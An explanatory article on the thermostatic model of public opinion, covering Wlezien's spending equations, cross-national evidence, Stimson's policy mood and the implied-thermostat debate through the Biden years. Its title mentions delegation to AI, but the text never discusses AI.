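# Thermostatic public opinion: how publics push back against the direction of policy, and whether they would resist gradual delegation to AI

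## What does it mean to say that public opinion works like a thermostat?

The thermostatic model of public opinion, a theory in political science, holds that when government does more of something, such as spending on defense or welfare, the public tends to ask for less of it, and when government does less, the public tends to ask for more. A household thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off once the room is warm enough. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien compare the public to the thermostat and policymakers to the furnace or air conditioner.

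American opinion on defense spending in the early 1980s is a clear example. Ronald Reagan had campaigned for president on a stronger military. The trend tables in Gallup's *Military and National Defense* show that 51% of Americans polled a week after he took office in January 1981 said the country was spending too little on defense, while 15% said too much. Reagan then began his buildup. By November 1982 only 16% said too little and 41% said too much, and by January 1985 the figures were 11% and 46%.

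The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, shows the same turn. Smith's *Red in the Morning* reports that support for more defense spending in that survey stood above 60% in 1980, fell by half within two years and bottomed out at 15% in 1985, the largest swing on any question in the survey's history up to then. Meanwhile, real defense spending rose about 39%, from $69.5 billion in 1979 to $96.8 billion in 1985 (in 1972 dollars). Smith thought Americans had come to agree that spending now met the country's needs, not that they had turned against the military. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* is consistent with this. It found that the public felt more secure militarily, which it attributed partly to Reagan's spending.

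### Too much, too little, but not how much

In the thermostatic model, the policy level, P, is the amount of policy in place, such as the money a legislature appropriates or the rules in force. The preferred level, P*, is the amount the public wants. Because people differ, *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995), the article that gave the model its name, uses the median person's preference to represent the public's. The relative preference, R, is P* minus P, so when R is above zero, the public wants more policy than it has.

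Researchers estimate R from a survey question that has hardly changed since 1973, which asks whether the country is spending too much, too little, or about the right amount on areas such as defense, health and welfare. They subtract the percentage who answer "too much" from the percentage who answer "too little" and call the result net support. In Gallup's figures, net support for more defense spending fell from +36 in January 1981 to −25 in November 1982 and −35 in 1985.

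Net support is a crude measure. Wlezien notes that between a quarter and a half of respondents usually pick "about the right amount", and net support cannot separate those who are nearly ready to ask for more from those who are nearly ready to ask for less. As Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin (2025) point out in *What moves (spending) mood?*, respondents can also ask for more of everything without giving up anything else or paying more tax.

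Pollsters do not simply ask people how much spending they want because, Wlezien argues, it would "border on the absurd" to suppose that ordinary people have a specific figure in mind. American opinion on foreign aid supports his point. Aid takes about 1% of the federal budget, but *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025), a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that the median respondent guessed 20%. The median respondent also said the share should be at least 10%, which, taken literally, would make aid about ten times as large as it is.

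When Americans say they want foreign aid to be 10% of the budget, they seem to be naming a number below their wrong guess about current spending rather than a considered target. In the same month, KFF (2025), a health policy research organization, asked whether the country spends too much or too little on foreign aid, and 58% said "too much" while 11% said "too little". After interviewers told people that aid is about 1% of the budget, "too much" dropped to 34% and "too little" rose to 28%. If Americans really had a preferred level of 10%, nearly everyone who heard the true figure should have answered "too little".

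The KFF experiment also shows that R depends on perception. Net support moved from −47 to −6 during one interview, while the aid budget did not change. Strictly speaking, then, a survey measures the difference between what people want and what they believe they have. The model works only to the extent that people's beliefs about policy change when policy changes.

### The two equations

The public's half of the model is a subtraction:

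```
R(t) = P*(t) − P(t)
```

Here t is the year. The government's half describes how policy changes in reply:

```
change in P(t) = g × R(t−1)
```

The number g is the government's responsiveness, the fraction of last year's gap that it closes this year. The one-year lag is there because governments settle most of a year's budget during the year before, as Soroka and Wlezien (2004) explain in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that preceded the book of the same title. Their full version adds other influences on policy, such as which party governs, and a term for chance.

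The system corrects itself because the two effects have opposite signs. P has a minus sign in the public's equation because more policy reduces demand for more. R has a plus sign in the government's equation because more demand leads to more policy. An increase in P therefore lowers R, which holds back the next increase in P. Engineers call this negative feedback, where "negative" does not mean bad. If both signs were plus, each increase in policy would raise demand for more.

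Suppose the public would be content at 100, policy stands at 80, and P* does not move.

| Year | P if g = 0.5 | R | P if g = 1.5 | R | P if g = 0 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 110 | −10 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 102.5 | −2.5 | 80 | 20 |

A government with g = 0.5 closes half the remaining gap each year, and the demand for more fades as the gap shrinks. With g = 1.5, the government responds to a gap of 20 with an increase of 30, which takes it to 110, 10 more than the public wants. The public then wants cuts, and the government cuts too far, so the demand for more returns, but each gap is half the size of the one before. With g = 0, the government doesn't respond, so the gap and the demand for more stay the same.

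In the table, each year's R equals the previous year's R multiplied by (1 − g). A government with g = 1 closes the gap in one step. For any g between 0 and 2, the gap eventually closes. At exactly 2, policy swings back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow.

Demand for more can also persist when the government responds to it. Suppose P* rises by 5 every year, g is 0.5, and the starting gap is 10. Each year the government adds 5, but the public's preferred level also rises by 5, so the gap stays at 10. A lasting majority for "more" therefore does not by itself show that politicians are ignoring the public.

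The two halves are separate claims. The thermostatic response is only the public's half, the shift in R against the latest change in P. Political scientists call the government's half policy representation. The public can respond to policy even when the government ignores public opinion, because policy also changes for other reasons. But Soroka and Wlezien (2009) argue in *The Thermostatic Model* that representation depends on the public's response, because politicians gain little by doing what people want if people never notice what politicians do.

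### Two ways for demand to rise

Because R is P* minus P, it can rise either because policy falls or because people come to want more. Suppose P* is 100 and P is 90, so R is 10. If the government cuts policy to 80, R rises to 20. If some event instead persuades people that they need more, and P* rises to 110, R also rises to 20. A pollster who sees only R cannot tell which happened. Only the cut produces negative feedback, in which opinion responds to a policy change by pushing against it.

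Wlezien writes the point as an equation in changes:

```
change in R = change in P* − change in P
```

Opinion on defense spending has shown both kinds of movement. In Smith's figures, support for more defense spending rose from 29% to over 60% between 1978 and 1980. Smith attributes the increase to the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and the seizure of American diplomats in Iran, so it was a rise in P* rather than a thermostatic response to policy.

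The cause of the fall that followed is less clear. Smith attributes much of the drop between 1980 and 1982 to the shock of Afghanistan wearing off, which would mean that P* was coming back down. But in his own data, the share of Americans expressing extreme dislike of the Soviet Union peaked in 1982, at 45%, and had fallen to 27.5% by 1986. If dislike of the Soviet Union is a fair guide to how much defense people wanted, P* was still high when support for more spending had already collapsed, and the buildup is the better explanation of the collapse. It is an imperfect guide, though, because the hostages in Iran had come home in January 1981, and relief at their return could have lowered P* without changing feelings about the Soviet Union. After 1982, rising defense spending and an easing sense of threat probably both reduced support for more spending.

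Since surveys almost never ask about P* directly, researchers use stand-ins that should move with it. Wlezien used net dislike of the Soviet Union for defense and people's expectations about the economy for social programs. Others have used unemployment or income inequality. If R still moves against P after controlling for the stand-in, the evidence for a thermostatic response is much stronger, though it depends on how well the stand-in tracks P*. The choice of stand-in also affects how much of the change in opinion researchers attribute to the thermostatic response. Van Hauwaert and colleagues studied American preferences on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1973 to 2019 and concluded that the movement these preferences share reflects changes in preferred levels and responses to spending about equally.

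The same arithmetic can hide a response. If P and P* both rise by 10 in the same year, R does not change. The flat line in the polls may look like indifference when people have noticed the increase in P and want more than they used to.

### What the loop needs

A change in policy leads to a correction only if five conditions hold. People must be able to see the change, and information about it must reach them. Their preferred level of policy must stay steady enough for them to notice that policy has moved relative to it. Someone in a position to act must receive the public's signal, and the government must act on it.

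Wlezien chose the federal budget for his test largely because it is visible, since a legislature appropriates a definite sum once a year. Much of what governments do has no such number. People also need to learn of a change, and even a definite one can go unreported. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), a podcast interview, Soroka and Wlezien describe finding that television and newspaper coverage gives people a good signal of which way national policy is heading. Their 2004 paper adds that the signal is less clear where several governments share responsibility for the same policy, as in a federation.

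People can misjudge the level of spending and still respond when it changes. Someone who always believes that foreign aid's share of the budget is 19 points higher than it is would still notice a 2-point increase and react to it. But Americans' guesses about foreign aid do not seem to follow the budget. IGC (2026), an institute at Florida State University, reports that across several decades of surveys Americans have put foreign aid at roughly 20% to 25% of the budget, while the true share has consistently been 1% or less. People cannot react to changes they do not notice, which may help explain why Wlezien found no reliable public response to spending on foreign aid.

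The model allows the preferred level, P*, to change, but the feedback loop would stop working if P* rose and fell with P. If people's preferred level soon rose by 10 whenever P rose by 10, R would end up unchanged.

Opinion polls are the obvious way for politicians to gauge public opinion, though political scientists disagree about how much polls have helped. Soroka and Wlezien cite John Geer's argument that polling made it easier for politicians to know what the public wants, and David Karol's argument that it has not improved representation. Politicians also have to care what the public wants, which depends on salience, the importance of an issue to the public and the attention it gets. The 2004 paper accounts for this by multiplying the government's response by a salience score between 0 and 1. If g = 0.5 and salience is 0.2, the government closes a tenth of the gap in a year, so an initial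 demand of 20 is still 18 a year later. With full salience, it would be 10.

Whether a government then acts depends partly on its institutions. Soroka and Wlezien expected parliamentary systems to adjust policy to opinion less reliably than presidential ones, because a cabinet controls what comes before parliament, and parliament's main check on it, bringing the government down, is too drastic for small adjustments. In a presidential system, a separate legislature can scale back a proposal that goes too far. Wlezien concluded that even in the United States, policy only partly follows opinion. American spending preferences grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s. If policymakers had responded to opinion alone, the gaps between the spending people wanted and the spending they got would have closed too quickly for such long swings to appear.

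### From steering to measurement

Political scientists described politics as a self-correcting system before they had evidence for it. Karl Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government* (1963) borrowed from control engineering and, according to Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985), treated "steering" as a crucial problem of government. In 1965, David Easton described a political system in which citizens' demands and support lead to decisions, which then affect the next round of demands. Wlezien names both as the roots of the thermostatic model. Thirty years after Easton, he added a version that could be tested against data by comparing a yearly survey with yearly appropriations.

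Wlezien was also going against a long tradition. In a 1964 essay that shaped the study of public opinion for a generation, Philip Converse argued that most citizens hold few connected political beliefs and that many of their answers to pollsters are little better than guesses. Such people seem unlikely to adjust their preferences as policy changes. Wlezien conceded that his model might look far too mechanical, and that it requires more of the public than even *The Rational Public* (1992), in which Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued that collective opinion is stable and changes in understandable ways.

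Still, Converse could be right about most individuals and the model could hold for the public as a whole. Suppose four fifths of the people in a survey guess, and their guesses cancel out because half say "too little" and half say "too much". The remaining fifth follow the news. If they all switch from "too little" to "too much" after a large spending increase, net support falls from +20 to −20, and the survey shows a clear thermostatic response even though most of the public has no idea what happened. But if a slogan or rumor pushes the inattentive four fifths in one direction, their guesses no longer cancel out and will outweigh the answers of the people who know what the government did.

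## What is the evidence from government spending?

The Reagan buildup is a single episode, so it cannot by itself show how strongly opinion responds to spending. For each year from 1977 to 1991, Wlezien compared the change in Americans' net support for spending with the change in what Congress appropriated. He did this for defense and for five social programs: big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare.

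### Matching polls to budgets

Wlezien measured net support using the General Social Survey, whose interviews take place between February and April. The survey did not run in 1979 or 1981, so he used Roper and Gallup polls for those years.

He measured policy by appropriations, the sums that Congress votes, rather than outlays, the money that agencies later pay out. He had to judge which parts of the budget matched the survey's categories. For "welfare", he used the Income Security budget heading, excluding retirement, disability and unemployment insurance. For "big cities", he used Community and Regional Development, excluding disaster relief. He then calculated each year's percentage change, adjusted for inflation.

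He used dislike of the Soviet Union as his stand-in for P* on defense. To measure it, he took a question that asked people to rate Russia from −5 to +5 and subtracted the percentage who liked the country from the percentage who disliked it. For the social programs, his stand-in was a University of Michigan survey question about whether the next five years would bring good times or widespread unemployment. Robert Durr had found that Americans become more liberal as they grow more optimistic about the economy, so they should want more social spending when they are optimistic.

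Politicians who follow the polls cannot create a false thermostatic result. They would raise spending when public demand for it was rising, which would make spending and demand move together and hide some of the public's response.

### The defense equation

For defense, Wlezien's estimates give this equation:

```
change in net support = 11.53
                      + 0.66 × change in net dislike of the Soviet Union this year
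                      + 0.60 × change in net dislike last year
                      − 2.70 × growth in defense appropriations (%)
```

Each extra percentage point of growth in appropriations lowered the change in net support by 2.70 points. That estimate is more than six times its standard error of 0.41, which measures how far chance might throw the estimate off. The equation accounts for 84% of the variation in yearly changes in net support.

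If dislike of the Soviet Union stays the same for two years, the equation gives these results:

| Growth in defense appropriations | Change in net support |
|---|---|
| −5% | +25.0 |
| 0% | +11.5 |
| 4.3% | about 0 |
| 10% | −15.5 |

A frozen budget therefore makes people want more spending, and the budget has to grow by about 4.3% after inflation to keep net support level. The required growth is higher when people feel more threatened. If net dislike of the Soviet Union rises by 10 points, net support rises by 6.6 points that year and another 6.0 the next. Congress would have to increase appropriations by 6.7% in the first year to keep net support level.

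Wlezien concluded that the amount Americans wanted spent on defense grew by about 4.3% a year, and the amount they wanted spent on social programs by about 8%. He noted that the economy grew more slowly than either. The survey let people ask for more spending without paying for it, so these figures shouldn't be read as the budgets they would have chosen. The 11.53 also includes the effect of anything else that pushed demand up at a steady rate.

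The result does not depend on the Reagan buildup. When Wlezien left out 1981 and 1982, the years of fastest growth, the estimate fell only to −2.46, with a standard error of 0.67. It also does not depend entirely on his stand-in, dislike of the Soviet Union. Without it, growth in appropriations and the change in net support still had a correlation of −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But fifteen years is a short series for an equation with four estimated numbers.

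By contrast, Thomas Hartley and Bruce Russett found in 1992 that the American public did not adjust its views to defense budgets. Wlezien attributes the disagreement largely to timing. Most of the public's response to a year's appropriations already appears in polls from the previous December, soon after Congress has settled them. Hartley and Russett averaged all the polls from each calendar year, which mixed answers from before the decision with answers from after it.

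People seem to respond to news of Congress's spending decision. By the time of the December polls, agencies have had only a few months to spend the money, so new ships and aircraft cannot yet have made anyone feel safer. Wlezien also found no separate response to outlays, or to the amounts requested before Congress decided.

### Why social programs look different

When Wlezien tested each social program against its own appropriations, he found a detectable response only for welfare.

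| Program | Effect on net support of 1% growth in the program's appropriations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Health | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Education | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Environment | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| Big cities | −0.01 | 0.03 |

He then replaced each program's own appropriations with the total for all five, and this time the response was clear. Over fifteen years of data, or 75 program-years, a 1% rise in total social appropriations lowered the change in net support for each program by 0.18 points, with a standard error of 0.04. Even opinion on welfare followed the total more closely than it followed welfare's own budget.

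Wlezien's explanation is that people hear general news about social spending, such as that Reagan cut "social programs", but rarely hear what happened to each program's budget. Someone who knows only that social spending is being cut will want more spent on schools, health and cities, even if Congress has not cut the schools budget. Van Hauwaert and colleagues, using data up to 2019, also found that Americans respond to overall social spending.

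Even so, the public responds much less to social spending than to defense spending. Compared with a frozen budget, 10% growth in defense appropriations lowers net support for defense by 27 points, while 10% growth in total social appropriations lowers net support for each social program by less than 2 points. Wlezien thinks this is because people learn less about social budgets. His evidence is that better-educated Americans responded more strongly to social appropriations, whereas people at every level of education responded to defense.

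Information may not account for the whole gap, though. Defense is one budget with one broad purpose. A 1% rise in total social spending might include a large increase for health and none for the environment, so even fully informed people would have no reason to change their minds about environmental spending.

Support for social spending also depends on demand for defense spending. When a growing Soviet threat raised demand for defense by 10 points, net support for each social program fell by about 1 point. Wlezien concluded that the effect runs only in this direction, because he found no reliable sign that demand for social programs lowers demand for defense. But his estimate of the reverse effect was the same size (−0.10), and its standard error was 0.86 instead of 0.03, so it was too imprecise to show whether the reverse effect exists.

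### Britain and Canada

In their 2004 paper, Soroka and Wlezien ran similar tests on Britain, Canada and a longer series of American data. They used Gallup polls for Britain, where Gallup asked the question until 1995, and mainly Environics polls for Canada from 1984 to 2002. The British and Canadian governments do not provide appropriations figures, so they used outlays for all three countries, which probably understates the public's response. When they measured American defense policy by appropriations instead, the estimated response nearly doubled.

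The British responded strongly to defense spending. A rise of £1 billion, or about 4%, lowered net support by 15 points. In the United States, a rise of $10 billion, or about 3.3%, lowered it by 2.1 points. The American figure covers only the immediate effect, which exaggerates the contrast. But Soroka and Wlezien judged the British more responsive even after allowing for the difference in budget size.

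Spending on different domestic programs tends to rise and fall together. If health and education budgets both grow and people then want less of both, they may be responding to each budget or only to the general trend. To separate these possibilities, Soroka and Wlezien split changes in each program's spending into those it shared with other domestic programs and those specific to it. If health spending jumps while spending on other programs stays flat, the jump is specific to health, and only people who follow the health budget should respond to it.

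The table shows which kind of spending moved opinion in each area.

| Area | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defense spending | Defense spending | Defense spending, weakly |
| Welfare | Welfare spending | Not tested | Welfare spending |
| Health | Overall domestic spending; health's own effect unclear | Health spending | Overall domestic spending |
| Education | Overall domestic spending | Education spending | Overall domestic spending |
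| Environment | Overall domestic spending | Not tested | Overall domestic spending |
| Roads or transport | Not tested | Overall domestic spending | No clear response |

Two of these entries are less certain than they look. American health spending followed the overall trend so closely (a correlation of 0.98) that it had almost no separate movement to test. For Canadian welfare, Soroka and Wlezien report a significant response to welfare's own spending, but the printed standard error (1.93) is larger than the size of the estimate (−1.78). Either the table has a misprint or the finding does not hold. In their simpler test, which did not split the spending, Canadians did respond to the welfare budget.

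The economic stand-in for P* also worked poorly. Soroka and Wlezien used the "misery index", the sum of unemployment and inflation. When it rose, the British wanted more spending on education, Canadians wanted less on health and the environment, and American opinion on social programs hardly changed. Economic conditions may affect countries differently, but the index could also be a poor measure of P*. This makes the evidence on domestic programs weaker than the evidence on defense, where dislike of Russia, as measured in American surveys, tracked demand for spending in both the United States and Britain.

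### Salience and its limits

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien studied nineteen spending areas across the three countries. They found strong evidence that publics respond to spending, and they attributed differences in the response between areas partly to salience. When an issue matters to people, they pay attention to it and the news media cover it, so they are more likely to learn that a budget has changed. In a later interview with the Niskanen Center, Soroka and Wlezien said the response holds on average, over decades, in large and salient areas such as defense, welfare and health.

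The American results mostly fit this explanation. Wlezien found no reliable response to spending on foreign aid, crime or space exploration, and other researchers had already shown that Americans cared much less about all three than about defense and social programs. Without that independent evidence, the explanation would be circular, because the lack of response would be the only sign that an issue lacked salience. The 2004 paper comes close to this circularity when it infers from Canadians' weak response to defense spending that defense matters only modestly to them, though it also cites earlier research that supports this.

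The British responded to the education budget itself, while Americans and Canadians responded only to the general trend in spending. Salience does not easily explain this difference, since it seems unlikely that the British cared more about schools. Soroka and Wlezien point instead to federalism, which makes it less clear which government is responsible for a policy. Britain's central government controlled most policy in the period they studied, while Canada and the United States divide control between national and regional governments. They had expected the response to be strongest in Britain and weakest in Canada, and it was. But the three countries differ in many other ways, so the ranking is only modest evidence that federalism is the cause.

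People might instead be responding to the results of spending. If a bigger police budget reduces crime, people may want less spending on crime because they feel safer, even if they never hear about the budget. In *Public Responsiveness Explored*, a chapter of the book, Soroka and Wlezien (2009) tested this idea partly by comparing responses to crime spending with responses to the crime rate. They concluded that the public was responding to budget policy. The early response to defense appropriations also supports this conclusion, because people changed their answers before the money could have achieved much.

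### Rising welfare spending and steady demand

American welfare spending has grown over the decades, yet net support for more of it has stayed fairly level. This seems to conflict with the thermostatic model, in which a growing program should gradually satisfy demand. Wlezien and Soroka (2019), in *Trends in Public Support for Welfare Spending*, argued that the public's preferred level of spending must have been rising too.

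They found that economic changes together account for the upward trend in the preferred level of welfare spending, while changes in the makeup of the population explain little of it. Part of the support for welfare spending rises in good times and part rises in bad times. National income is the most likely source of the long rise, since unemployment goes up and down and growing income inequality has held support down. People seem to want a more generous welfare system as their country gets richer, even though each increase in spending satisfies some of the demand.

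This argument assumes that the public responds thermostatically. People would also give steady answers if they had never noticed the growth in welfare spending, or had come to see each new level as normal. The earlier studies rule out complete inattention, because they found that Americans respond when welfare spending changes. But the 1995 equations include a constant and the 2004 equations include a trend, and these terms absorb any steady rise in demand. The estimates therefore come from periods when spending departed from its usual path, such as a year of unusually fast growth or a sudden cut. They are good evidence that people notice those departures, but much weaker evidence that people notice a budget that grows by the same small amount every year.

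## Does the public's general mood move against the party in power?

Since 1952, Americans have usually become more conservative while a Democrat was president and more liberal while a Republican was. The evidence comes from policy mood, an estimate of the public's general leaning toward more or less government. The political scientist James Stimson introduced it in 1991, arguing that opinions on different issues move together. Mood covers many more issues than the budgets Wlezien studied, but it is harder to interpret because no single measure of policy corresponds to it.

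### How Stimson measures mood

Pollsters change their questions as politics changes. In the early 1950s they asked Americans about domestic communism, and decades later they asked about climate change. Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, used 154 questions to estimate mood from 1952 to 2016. He had 3,308 yearly results, out of the 10,010 he would have had if pollsters had asked every question every year.

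Stimson compares results only between years in which pollsters asked the same question, because some liberal proposals are more popular than others. If he averaged all the results for each year, a year in which pollsters happened to ask about the popular proposals would look liberal. He scores each result as the liberal share of the liberal and conservative answers combined, then takes the ratio between a question's scores in different years.

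These invented figures show how the ratios connect years that have no question in common:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care question, % liberal | not asked | 45 | 50 |
| Income gap question, % liberal | 66 | 60 | not asked |
| Mood, if year 3 equals 100 | 99 | 90 | 100 |

The health care score in year 2 is 0.9 times its score in year 3, so mood in year 2 is 90. The income gap score in year 1 is 1.1 times its score in year 2, so mood in year 1 is 99. Stimson works backward through the series in this way, then forward, and averages the two results. He also smooths the series to reduce sampling error, but smoothing can make a sudden change look more gradual than it was.

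Questions that follow the common movement more closely get more weight. Stimson then converts the results back to percentages. A mood score of 60 means that the typical question, after this weighting, gets liberal answers from 60% of the people who take a side. It doesn't mean that 60% of Americans are liberals. The level depends partly on which proposals pollsters ask about, so changes in mood are more informative than its level.

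Even a good estimate of mood leaves out most of the changes in opinion on particular issues. Stimson reports that the movement shared across issues typically accounts for somewhat under 40% of the variation in a diverse set of policy questions.

The index also mixes two kinds of question. Some ask whether government should do more than it does now, which measures relative preference, R. Others ask what government should do, which comes closer to the preferred level, P*. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw built a separate estimate of mood without the first kind, and Stimson found that it correlated at 0.78 with his own between 1992 and 2012. The agreement suggests that both methods measure something real, but it complicates a thermostatic reading of mood. If P* stays fixed, only answers about "more" or "less" should change when policy does. Either people answer both kinds of question by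 comparing proposals with current policy, or much of the change in mood comes from changes in P*.

### The pattern since 1952

The public's policy mood was most conservative in 1952 and 1980, as Tesler (2025) notes in *Americans are in an unusually liberal fiscal policy mood*. In both years a Republican won the White House from the Democrats. According to the Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019), the most liberal annual estimate up to then was for 2018, Donald Trump's second year as president. The previous high was in 1961, just after Republican Dwight Eisenhower's eight years as president.

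The public's mood does not always move against the party in power. Americans' spending preferences, which closely track mood, grew more conservative through the 1970s, although Republicans held the presidency until January 1977. A public responding only to the president's party should have grown more liberal for most of the decade.

In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and Stimson connected mood to elections and laws. A liberal mood helps Democrats win elections and encourages politicians in office to pass liberal laws. Those laws satisfy some of the demand, so mood becomes more conservative, which helps Republicans. On this account, a party that passes the laws it wants weakens the demand that helped elect it. Grossmann and Wlezien found in *A Thermostatic Model of Congressional Elections* that voters turn against parties that push policy to the left or right, which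 fits this account.

Van Hauwaert and colleagues cite studies of public mood in Britain, Spain, the Netherlands and other countries, where opinions on different issues move together, as they do in the United States. That supports the idea of a general mood but does not show that it moves against the governing party. But John Bartle, Sebastian Dellepiane-Avellaneda and Stimson estimated the political center in Britain from 1950 to 2005 and found that it shifts in response to government activity.

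### Do people respond to policy or to the president's party?

In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (2021), Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and a colleague think that on most issues Wlezien's model requires people to know too much about what government is doing. They propose an "implied thermostat" that requires people to know only which party holds the White House and that Democrats generally want government to do more and Republicans less. From this, people can infer which way policy is moving.

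Atkinson and colleagues give the example of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. Its central requirement, that individuals buy insurance, came from the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the whole plan resembled one that the Republican Mitt Romney had put forward in Massachusetts. Americans still saw the law as decisively liberal. Atkinson and colleagues argue that people judged it by the party that passed it.

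*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by the same four researchers (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues), shows how this shortcut could produce a cycle even if nobody's preferred level ever changed. It places voters on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. Democrats govern at 30 and Republicans at 70. One third of voters are to the left of 30, one third are between the parties, and one third are to the right of 70.

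Under a Democratic president, only the left third of voters (33.3%) wants government to do more. When a Republican takes over, the middle third finds policy too far to the right and joins them, which raises the share to 66.7%. The left and right thirds don't change their answers. In reality, some people think policy is about right and new presidents change policy gradually, so the swings should be smaller and slower.

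The shortcut works only where the parties regularly disagree. Atkinson and colleagues therefore divide issues into partisan, nonpartisan and cultural-shift ones. On cultural-shift issues, changing social norms and the replacement of older generations by younger ones move opinion steadily in one direction, whichever party governs.

The working paper tests this by measuring how far opinion on each issue moved away from the president's party in an average year.

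| Class | Examples | Issues tested | Issues on which opinion moved away from the president's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | Taxes, health, business regulation | 21 | 20, about half of them by more than chance would explain |
| Nonpartisan | Social Security, space, public lands | 10 | 4, none by more than chance would explain |
| Cultural shift | Equal rights for black Americans, women and gay people | 3 | 1, by no more than chance would explain |

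On economic policy in general, opinion moved away from the president's party by 0.79 points a year, or about 6 points over an eight-year presidency. Twenty out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks because the issues overlap. The list includes economic policy as well as taxation, inflation and unemployment, and health as well as health care reform. The researchers also sorted the issues partly by judgment, and they describe the results as illustrations of a pattern rather than formal tests.

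The nonpartisan issues weaken the case that whether the public responds on an issue depends on its salience. Coggins and colleagues point out that crime and Social Security matter a great deal to Americans, yet opinion on them does not move against the president. They attribute this to the two parties usually having offered much the same policies in these areas.

This evidence does not show whether people respond to the president's party or to policy. Democratic presidents usually make policy more liberal, so we would expect opinion to become more conservative under Democrats in either case. Coggins and colleagues cite *The Macro Polity* for evidence that opinion responds even when government is not acting, which favors the party explanation. A more direct test needs measures of both policy and party.

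Van Hauwaert and colleagues estimated how Americans' net support for spending on education, the environment, health and welfare responded to total social spending between 1976 and 2019, controlling for national income and each area's own budget. They then added the president's party to see how much of the apparent response to spending it could explain.

| | Without the president's party | With the president's party |
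|---|---|---|
| Effect on net support of $1 trillion more in total social spending | −24.33 | −21.05 |
| Effect on net support of a Democratic president instead of a Republican | Not included | −3.069 |

The spending estimate shrank by only about 13%. In the second version, an extra $100 billion of social spending, in 2012 dollars, lowered net support by about 2.1 points in the same year. Having a Democrat in the White House lowered it by about 3 points, roughly the same effect as $146 billion of extra spending. So people seem to respond to both spending and the president's party. Part of the party effect may itself be a response to policy, because presidents issue rules and sign laws that do not appear in spending totals.

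The spending estimate has its own weakness, because national income, which Van Hauwaert and colleagues used as their stand-in for P*, rose almost in step with social spending (a correlation of 0.95). The equation can separate their effects only by using the relatively few years when the two diverged.

In the test, opinion on education did not respond reliably to the president's party, spending or national income. The party effect was only −0.701, which could easily be chance. The working paper had classed education as nonpartisan, so its theory predicts a weak party effect. The party effect was clear on the environment, health and welfare.

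The president's party may also matter more than it used to. Wlezien's 1995 study found no sign that it affected public opinion, but several recent studies have found an effect. If people increasingly judge policy by who governs, the public mood could turn against a president who has changed very little, and could fail to respond to changes that both parties support.

### Direct spending and tax breaks

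A government can help people pay for housing or health care by spending money directly or by taxing them less. Both cost the treasury money, but tax breaks are less visible as government programs. Christopher Ellis and Christopher Faricy found that growth in direct social spending made the public's mood more conservative, while growth in tax breaks such as the mortgage interest deduction made it more liberal, as Sides (2013) reports in *How government spending moves public opinion*.

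Ellis and Faricy argue that people see direct benefits and tax breaks as different kinds of policy. Direct benefits tend to help poorer and more vulnerable people and enlarge the government's role, while tax breaks tend to favor wealthier people and leave more to private companies. Growth in tax breaks therefore looks to the public like a move to the right, even when it costs as much as a new program.

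Both responses were stronger among people with more education, who are more likely to follow politics. That suggests people were learning something about the policies themselves. But if tax breaks grow faster under Republican presidents and direct spending under Democratic ones, some of the difference could still be a response to the president's party.

### The Biden years

Under both explanations, the public mood should have turned conservative during Joe Biden's presidency, because he was a Democrat who expanded federal programs. In January 2025, Stimson's index ran only to 2023, and mood still looked liberal. Stimson expected a sharp drop in liberalism once the data covered Biden's full term, as Fleisher (2025) reports in *Where Trump does — and doesn’t — have a mandate*.

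The prediction failed. In July 2025, Stimson extended the series through 2024, and Tesler reports that mood remained historically liberal throughout Biden's term. If anything, support for government services rose slightly between 2020 and 2024. In the 2024 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, support for expanding those services was the highest since the survey began asking about them in 1982. But opinion on immigration moved to the right over the same years.

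Stimson's index could not have captured the immigration shift, because it leaves the issue out. The Comparative Agendas Project says the index's main questions concern older disputes over the size of government and the welfare state. This explains how mood and immigration opinion could diverge, but not why opinion on the older disputes failed to turn against Biden.

Tesler's explanation is that Republicans attacked Biden mainly on cultural issues such as immigration. They had less to say against his economic policies, including the 2021 infrastructure law and the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which were relatively popular. If Tesler is right, a thermostatic response requires people to hear the parties fighting over the issue, not just to know the president's party.

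Opinion on health care fits this explanation. Support for a government role fell during the fight over Obama's health law, rose when Trump tried to repeal the law, and kept rising under Biden. Trade, another issue outside the index, also gives some support. Trump made trade restrictions central to his politics, and Americans became more favorable to trade in both of his terms. Good Authority's *Trade public opinion is already moving away from Trump* reports that about 60% viewed trade favorably in 2024 and 81% in 2025.

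Other polling fits less well. Fleisher cites Pew Research Center surveys on whether Americans want a bigger or smaller government. The share wanting a bigger one fell from 52% in 2020 to 46% in 2024, while the share wanting a smaller one rose from 45% to 51%. This is a clear conservative shift on the kind of question that Stimson says influences his index most. So some opinion about the size of government turned against Biden even though the overall index did not. Tesler's explanation would need to account for why answers to this question changed and answers to the one about government services did not.

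Tesler also gives no measure of how often Republicans attacked Biden on each issue. Without one, it is easy to conclude afterward that the parties fought over whichever issues opinion moved on. A fair test would count the attacks first and then check whether opinion moved most on the issues with the most attacks.

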